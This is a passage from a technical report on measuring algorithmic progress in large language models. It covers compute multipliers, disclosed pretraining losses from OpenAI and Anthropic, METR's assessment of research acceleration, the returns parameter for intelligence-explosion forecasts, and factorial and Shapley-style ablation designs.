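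Zhu's index also depends heavily on the quality scale. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly price decline by 0.49 log points. Two scales can rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them, which matters for any measure that holds quality fixed.

Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best models rose 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When the study held the cost of running the benchmark fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast.

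### One measure or several

Different measures of algorithmic progress can look interchangeable when their rates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: the training compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and the 3× a year from falling prices. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. But the first comes from pretraining loss and the last from the cost of running models, so their agreement does little to confirm either one.

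Tadepalli gives a reason to keep at least two measures separate. In his model of AI research, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. Combining the two into one measure implies that many weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher, which he finds implausible.

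His own calculation shows how hard it is to keep such measures separate. The model includes the rate of progress in inference efficiency, and his main source for it, the analysis of falling prices, gives about 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond. Because that estimate relies on few models and a short period, he averages it with three estimates from training, although he says they measure the wrong thing. The combined rate is 2.5× a year.

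The argument for a single measure is that people need one to make decisions. A lab choosing between a better optimizer and a better verifier has to compare them, and a regulator who sets a threshold in FLOP needs to know how much capability that amount of compute now produces. If there are several measures, a developer can also choose the most flattering one.

A single number is reasonable for a specific decision if it is reported with the benchmark, the expected number of answers and the treatment of any teacher model. The field as a whole has no typical workload that would settle these choices. Separate figures for training compute, cost per answer and the range of tasks a model can do are more informative for the field, because improving one often worsens another.

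## What AI developers measure internally

AI developers can retrain last year's method at this year's budget and test changes that outsiders don't know about. They publish very little of what they find, and most of that comes from a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 while debating how to slow down frontier development.

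### Amodei's compute multipliers

In Amodei's example, a 2× "compute multiplier" lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many of these multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and rarely very large ones of about 10×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes the passage at length.

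He guesses that the total is about 4× a year. A 2020 paper by his team gave a rate of 1.68× a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

If the gains are independent, eight small ones are enough for a year's progress, since 1.2⁸ is about 4.3. One medium gain and four small ones give 4.1×. A single 10× gain would equal about 20 months of progress at the usual rate.

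A 4× year therefore needs no breakthrough, which makes the guess easier to believe. But a total built from many small gains is sensitive to small errors in each. If the eight gains were really 1.1× each, the total would be 2.1×. On the scaling curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a 1.2× gain cuts reducible loss by only 1.7%, a difference that a slightly mistuned baseline could produce. Developers also keep the changes that did best in their tests, so random errors will tend to inflate the measured gains.

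Amodei did not explain how his company combines the multipliers. His example uses the same 2× at $10 million and $100 million, which assumes the gain doesn't depend on scale. He also counted ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, so his 4× is closer to a saving in money than in FLOP.

### Byrnes's five categories

At 4× a year, seven years of work on Transformers would make training about 16,000 times more efficient. Byrnes thinks this is far too much. He sorts progress into five categories:

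| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Mixture-of-experts, activation functions, optimizers | Under 10× since 2018, not counting the Transformer |
| Methods for long texts | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Optimizations for one set-up | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version |
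| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| Changes that aren't about efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

The estimate for core methods multiplies three factors: 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for everything they left out. The upper end is 9×. The last factor is a guess, and the other two rely on small-scale experiments. Using the 7× that Tian and colleagues predicted for mixture-of-experts would raise the upper end to 21×.

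Byrnes thinks optimizations have a ceiling, because chips can't run faster than their peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Each new generation of chips brings new bottlenecks, so optimizations require constant work, but they can't keep providing another 10× gain every two years.

He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some of this work twice. Suppose a lab trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed. It doubles the number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%, so the lab now does twice as many operations per day. If an analyst records 2× growth in compute and the lab also reports a 1.5× software gain from restoring utilization, effective compute seems to have grown 3×.

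If the engineers are credited with a 1.5× gain, the extra chips alone contributed only 2 × 40/60 = 1.33×, and the product is again 2×. Byrnes's other example is a new chip that supports lower-precision arithmetic. If the staff make training work at that precision and costs fall by a factor of 1.3, outsiders will already have recorded the saving as cheaper hardware.

Byrnes infers that Amodei counted in this way because the other categories seem too small to explain the total. He has no other evidence, and he says he has no experience training language models. Amodei's definition explicitly includes running more efficiently on hardware, which does lower the cost of training.

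Some commenters replied that Amodei meant 4× as the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years. Byrnes answered that Amodei's view must still imply at least 3,000× over seven years. That seems too high, because the total would be about 790× if the yearly rate had climbed steadily from 1.68× to 4×. This is still some 80 times more than Byrnes allows for core methods, but data, long-text methods and optimizations could more plausibly account for a gap of 80× than one of 300×.

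One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3's version of mixture-of-experts has refinements that Gundlach and colleagues did not cover. In a heavy revision prompted by the comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5× to 10× and gave long-text methods their own category.

### Splitting nanochat's 600×

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000, while nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests this split:

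| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Core learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the total and the hardware factor are based on figures. The hardware factor of 6× comes from assuming that computation per dollar grew 30% a year for seven years. Byrnes chose the other three factors to multiply to the remaining 100×, and any three numbers with that product would fit equally well. He presents the split only as a sign that his categories could be consistent with the total.

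Measuring in training compute excludes hardware prices and most optimizations, which leaves a gain of 5 × 8 = 40× from recipes and data. Patel and Han measured a joint gain from these two of only about 15×. If the joint gain in nanochat is equally small, hardware and optimizations would have to account for 40× of the saving instead of 15×. A run costs $73, so someone could settle part of this question by training nanochat on the kind of data used for GPT-2.

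### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss, and said the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback of informing competitors. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

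METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. In this fit, which Cotra and Denain published two days later, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

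An ordinary scaling law predicts the opposite. Let R be the reducible part of the loss and g the growth rate of effective compute. If R is proportional to C^(−α), then

yearly fall in loss = α · g · R

When effective compute grows steadily, the loss falls by less each year as R shrinks. For the loss to fall seven times faster at a lower R, g must have risen more than sevenfold, unless α also changed.

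It would be natural to convert the fall into a compute-equivalent gain, but the answer depends on the irreducible loss E, which OpenAI did not publish. The factor by which effective compute must grow to take the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 is

((0.90 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/α)

Borrowing α = 0.093 from the experiments on web text gives these values:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute |
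|---|---|
| 0 | 6× |
| 0.3 | 17× |
| 0.5 | 100× |
| 0.6 | 860× |

The exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown too, so the true range is even wider. These factors include growth in physical compute as well as better methods and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

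### Was there really a break in 2026?

The early part of the record is less steady than a straight line suggests. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released only a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

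gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the fast fall in 2026 is mostly delayed progress. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that it had been unable to put into larger runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

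This could change the estimated pace considerably. Averaged over the whole period, the fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in autumn 2026 is about 0.06 a year, nearly three times METR's early slope but well under half the recent one. If gw is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but nine months of data isn't enough to tell whether it will.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the losses may not be corrected for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have 11% more loss per token (1.00 instead of 0.90, for example). Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress around 2024 and make the flat stretch look flatter. It wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again in the opposite direction.

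The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text. Some of the random error cancels when models are compared, because all the models are tested on the same text. But the text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and comparing models doesn't remove that bias towards code. If a lab put more code into its training data, the loss would fall even if the model had improved at nothing else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a typical source of pretraining gains.

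### Anthropic's curve and objections

On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a curve of his own company's losses. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The two companies score their models on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

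Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after seeing Anthropic's curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's explanation for part of OpenAI's break. It also suggests that catching up doesn't fully explain the speedup, since Anthropic had no comparable stall to recover from.

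Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index differ, with o1 at 142.5, between the other two. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

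GPT-4.5's loss, 0.876, was lower than o3's, but it scored only 137. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push labs towards small pretrained models with much heavier, and possibly less safe, post-training.

The mismatch also appears in the trends. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by about 0.027 and the score rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 58 points a year, while Epoch AI reports about 14 a year for the best models since late 2024. The gap is large, although a ratio based on only two models is unreliable.

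METR describes its own capability index in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and uses it alongside Epoch AI's. Neither index has a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation in a research note of December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to solve a problem. Using tokens better raises benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better token use until 2025 and mainly from pretraining in 2026, its scores could have risen steadily throughout.

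METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the equal losses of GPT-4o and o3, but it also requires that gains from using tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. Alternatively, the index may respond weakly to whatever makes a model better at predicting OpenAI's code.

### How much compute Claude models take

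On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also thinks outsiders generally overestimate these figures and that many recent gains came from algorithms. McCandlish has since clarified that the training figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that because he said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

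Many of the totals that researchers estimate from published models depend on outside guesses of training compute. If a new model took a fifth of the compute that an analyst assumed, its gain over an older model is five times larger than the analyst calculated. If the analyst overestimated the older model's compute by the same factor, the two errors cancel. McCandlish gave only a ceiling for most of one year's models, without naming them, which is not enough to tell which case applies.

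He also used the disclosure to argue about regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers' models. This is a tenth of the level it had called a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

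The most detailed outside look at a developer's internal data is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

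METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

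METR guesses that AI assistance with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is about who did the research and doesn't show which changes to the models resulted. An AI system might have found a better optimizer, cleaned a dataset or only run the experiments faster.

Other causes could produce a similar curve. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor a year later. Anthropic's speedup may just reflect its later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that the data also fit well with a jump when Mythos, a larger class of model, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier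 one. METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, but not a jump followed by a steeper slope.

METR may have seen data that would distinguish these explanations. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that even this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. One outside observer whom Mowshowitz quotes suspects that the redacted items included Anthropic's pretraining losses, which the company had not yet released.

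### Single changes remain hidden

None of these disclosures gives a compute-equivalent gain for a named change. Amodei described the typical sizes of gains without giving examples, and a loss curve combines the effects of every change to methods, data and scale into one number per model.

The three Claude Sonnet models come closest to an experiment. Their losses barely differ, so most of the 10-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 probably came after pretraining. Using the earlier rough figure of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 10-point gain is equivalent to about 13× more compute. But this figure combines the effects of post-training methods, new training data and longer answers. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic's later acceleration, it would also mostly reflect a combination of such changes.

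Developers could use their own ablations to divide such packages further, and Amodei's multipliers suggest that they do. Davidson guesses that companies calculate their yearly gains by comparing the new model with last year's scaling curve, and proposes comparing both years' methods at equal compute. Either calculation gives a single total for the year. Publishing the gain from each change would show competitors which changes are worth copying. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

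## Proposed measurement designs and what forecasts need from them

The best measure of algorithmic progress depends on the forecast. Forecasters need the catch-up rate to predict when smaller developers will match today's best models. They need the gains available below a cap on training compute to predict how long the cap will hold back dangerous capabilities. They need the gains from new methods at constant training compute to predict whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Existing data rarely separates these quantities, and most proposals for better data come from people interested in acceleration on fixed hardware.

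### The returns parameter

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps accelerating without more hardware, depend heavily on the returns to software research, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both growth rates are logarithmic. Epoch AI explains that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency quadruples when r is 2.

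The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is r = 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. Each time cumulative research doubles, the number of AI researchers grows by a factor of 2^r. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^r times as long. If r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before and progress speeds up, while at r = 0.5 each takes 1.41 times as long and progress slows down.

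In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether real returns (r) are above or below one. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of one and are very uncertain, so even a modest bias in r can reverse a forecast.

The denominator is hard to measure too. Research inputs include staff, chips for experiments and, increasingly, work done by AI. An analyst who counts only staff and chips will understate how fast inputs are growing and overstate r. Lorica says one of two things he will watch closely in 2027 is AI's share of the work of developing new models.

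### How growing budgets can inflate r

The efficiency figures in the numerator come from years in which training budgets were growing. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts gives a gain of 1.1× when researchers discover it and 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold. An analyst looking back would record 4×, but with fixed hardware the gain would have stayed at 1.1×. On a logarithmic scale, the recorded gain is more than 14 times the gain that a forecast assuming fixed hardware should use.

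Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that if progress were half as fast at constant training compute, the estimate of r would also halve. An r of 1.4 would become 0.7, turning an explosion into a slowdown. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers imply a reduction of about this size, since on a log scale the 155× gain at fixed compute is 51% of the 21,400× historical gain.

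James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's August 2026 notes on the subject, argues that scale dependence could move a forecast either way. The lower historical rate is a reason to expect slower progress on fixed hardware. But he also suggests that new methods become available as training runs grow, so researchers in an explosion that starts when runs use 10³² FLOP might find many methods that are unavailable at 10²⁷. This seems a better argument for wide uncertainty than for a higher estimate, because there could also be few new methods to find at the larger scale.

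Scale dependence also matters for regulation. Tillman discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after 2.1 years a capped run would match what a run ten times larger can do today. If progress under the cap were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, this would take 4.2 years, which would weaken the case for restricting research. By the same reasoning, he doubts plans that would let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic progress. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a terrible implementation might beat an LSTM by 100× at current budgets, so researchers could hardly miss it.

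Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks existing estimates of r have errors in both directions. Some assume that efficiency grows 3× a year, and he now thinks 10× is closer. Correcting this multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. But the same estimates also attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs. If efficiency would have grown half as fast with constant compute, the two corrections almost cancel. This calculation is rough because the halving comes from experiments on pretraining loss, while Ho's 10× includes better data and post-training.

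Ho thinks that new methods could overcome the compute bottleneck if they gave large gains at a fixed budget, and that better data might do the same. He suspects such methods are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question, but he still sees around a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

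METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that growth in training compute did not speed up at the same time, and takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so we can't tell from its record how much progress would remain if that growth stopped.

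### Comparing methods at equal compute

Davidson wants companies to publish a figure that excludes the growth in compute. In his hypothetical example, a company's training budget grows from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the usual calculation gives about 3.3×.

For the equal-compute comparison, the company uses its 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, that is 76% of the usual figure. The corrected r would therefore exceed one only if the r calculated in the usual way were above about 1.3.

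Davidson nevertheless expects the real bias to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months and training budgets don't grow much in that time. In the example, the bias is indeed small if new methods arrive steadily. Suppose the company measures every quarter, and each quarter's methods are worth 2.5^(1/4), or 1.26×, at that quarter's starting budget. Growth in compute then inflates each quarterly figure by only about 1.8%. The four figures multiply to 2.7×, much closer to 2.5× than to 3.3×.

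His argument has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to rates that companies calculate in this way, and it is a guess that they do. Published estimates of r have relied on long historical trends such as the 3× a year. Second, frequent measurement can't remove the effect of compute growth from before a company adopted a method. Suppose a method gives no gain at 10²⁴ FLOP and a 2× gain at 10²⁶, and a company that has known about it for years adopts it at 10²⁶. Even an equal-compute comparison made that same week would show the full 2×, although the method would have given no gain without the growth in compute.

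Reasoning training may be a real example of a method that does little for small models. According to Epoch AI, it would plausibly have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. To detect such methods, a company would have to test its current methods at the budgets of several years ago as well as last year's.

In Davidson's example, the extra run would use 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the 2026 model's training budget, but it would make the estimate more reliable because the company would extrapolate its 2025 scaling curve by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. Comparing both years' methods at a tenth and a hundredth of the old budget would take much less compute, but the company would have to assume that the trend continues. In either case, it should retune the new methods for the smaller budget, or it will underestimate their gain.

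In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making such internal data public. Competitors would learn from a ratio like 2.5× how fast a company is improving, but not which changes to copy.

### Old recipes at modern scale

Outside researchers could test scale dependence by training old designs with more compute. Ho suggests larger ablations that also cover data and post-training. The comparison of LSTMs with Transformers is an obvious candidate, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and much of the historical total relies on extrapolating from them.

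Training LSTMs with 10²⁰ FLOP would already be informative. The fitted LSTM exponent of 0.067 implies that a Transformer could match an LSTM trained at that scale with about 93 times less compute. An exponent of 0.072, with the same gain in the tested range, implies about 58 times less. The two predictions differ by about 4% in reducible loss, which a well-tuned experiment should detect. Nearly all the compute would go to the LSTMs, since the matching Transformers need only 1% to 2% as much. Trying ten LSTM settings would take 10²¹ FLOP, and more chip time than that figure suggests, because LSTMs process text one token at a time and use modern chips inefficiently.

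The same experiment is harder for post-training. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training as a function of compute. The training's main value may be that models improve at tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and he knows of no publicly proposed way to measure that clearly. The results would also depend on every earlier choice of data and pretraining method.

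### Larger grids of data and recipes

Patel and Han's grid of seven recipes and seven corpora used budgets only up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it doesn't show whether data matters as much in large models. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A grid with larger budgets could test whether other improvements in data follow the same pattern.

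Running all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once at 10²¹ FLOP would take 4.9 × 10²² FLOP. Training only the oldest and newest recipes, each on the oldest and newest corpora, would answer most of the question. These four runs would take 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, plus the compute for smaller runs to establish the scaling curves. They would show how much the newest corpus improves each recipe and how much the newest recipe improves results on each corpus.

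At this budget, a model would have to train on all of OpenWebText more than six times, so part of the new corpus's advantage would come from its larger size. Training one more model on a random 9 billion tokens of the new corpus, repeated the same number of times, would separate the effect of size from the effect of quality.

### Varying data while the method stays fixed

Whitfill recommends experiments with random assignment to avoid the selection bias in estimates from published models. For instance, researchers could train one recipe on several amounts of data to measure the data exponent β.

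Once β is known, they can move the data term in Whitfill's equation to the left-hand side:

ln L + β · ln D = ln B − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

The regression now only has to estimate β_year, the effect of publication year. ε is a lab's departure from the trend over time, so it isn't correlated with the year and no longer biases the estimate.

This would show whether the estimate of 3× a year needs anything like the ninefold correction to its growth rate that Whitfill raised as a possibility. It should take fairly little compute, since seven recipes trained on five amounts of data come to 35 runs before tuning. The correction works only if β is similar for old and new recipes and at the sizes of the published models. The experiments and the regression must also treat irreducible loss the same way.

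Whitfill's alternative was to use an outside event that affects a lab's compute but not its methods. A delay in opening a data centre might qualify. Export controls on chips are more doubtful, because a company short of chips has a strong reason to find more efficient methods.

### Data that developers already have

Labs could provide some useful data without new training runs. Mowshowitz wants every frontier lab to publish its pretraining losses, even if the figures are at first comparable only among one company's models. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so forecasters would also need capability scores for the same models.

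Capability scores can show different trends in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. A forecaster who saw only one of these measures could mistake progress on one kind of task for a general trend.

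Cotra and Denain discuss what data would help to interpret the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. The training compute of each model would probably help most. Suppose the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 required 100× more effective compute, which is one possible value. If physical compute grew 20× between those models, better methods and data contributed 5×, but if it grew only 3×, they contributed about 33×. The compute figures would also help to test gw's backlog explanation.

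Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to publish the compute used to train each model, a figure they already know and could release right away. The most useful disclosure would list the compute for pretraining, post-training and any teacher models separately, because a single total can leave out a large part of it.

Pachocki and Anthropic have both acknowledged that disclosure has commercial drawbacks. METR adds that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

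### The cost of testing combinations

None of these designs divides the credit among many separate changes. Shapley averaging would, but it requires measuring the gain from every combination of changes. Ten changes have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Training one model for each at 10¹⁹ FLOP would take about 10²² FLOP, and trying five learning rates for each would raise that to about 5 × 10²².

A fractional factorial design, a standard tool in industrial experiments, tests a balanced subset of the possible combinations of changes. With three changes X, Y and Z, researchers could train four models instead of eight: one with none of the changes, and one each with X and Y, X and Z, and Y and Z. They would estimate the effect of X by subtracting the average log gain of the two models without X from the average of the two with X. Y and Z each appear in one model of each pair, so their separate effects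 cancel.

The saving depends on assuming that the improvements don't interact. Y and Z appear together only in a model without X, so any interaction between them distorts the estimate for X. If Y and Z together give 64% of the product of their separate gains, the estimated gain from X will be 1/√0.64, or 1.25, times its true value.

Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations requires weaker assumptions. For ten changes, a well-chosen set of 128 combinations can separate the effects of every change and every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. If there are no interactions, a similarly well-chosen set of 12 is enough to estimate the effect of each change. An ordinary ablation needs 11 runs, but the 12-run design makes the random error in each estimate about 2.4 times smaller because it uses every run in every estimate.

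Researchers can also sample orders of adoption by adding the ten changes one at a time in a random order, recording each gain, and repeating with other random orders. Each change's average log gain approaches its Shapley value however the changes interact, with a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a change's log gain varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.3, 20 orders give an estimate of its average to within about 7%.

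Pairing each order with its reverse makes this more efficient. Within each pair of orders, any two changes appear once with each ahead of the other, so if changes interact only in pairs, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, apart from measurement noise.

| Design for ten changes | Runs | Compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP per run | Assumption about interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10²² | None |
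| Factorial fraction | 128 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Only between pairs |
| Small factorial fraction | 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | No interactions |
| Twenty random orders | Up to 182 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | None, but with sampling error |
| One order and its reverse | 20 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | Only between pairs |

These results all apply to a single compute budget. The 128-run fraction has room for an eleventh factor, and researchers could use it for scale by training half the models with 10¹⁸ FLOP and half with 10¹⁹. This would show which gains change with compute and reduce the total compute to about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A tenfold range is narrow, so researchers would still have to extrapolate to the frontier.

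Tuning is a problem for every design in the table. If a new optimizer needs a lower learning rate with an older kind of normalization and nobody lowers it, the experiment will record an interaction that better tuning would have removed. Some mixtures of old and new components may not train at all. A missing run unbalances a factorial fraction and leaves a random order with a step whose gain nobody can calculate. Researchers could avoid some of these failures by sampling only orders that respect the dates of invention, but the credits would then describe the changes' historical contributions rather than their value to a lab choosing among all ten today.
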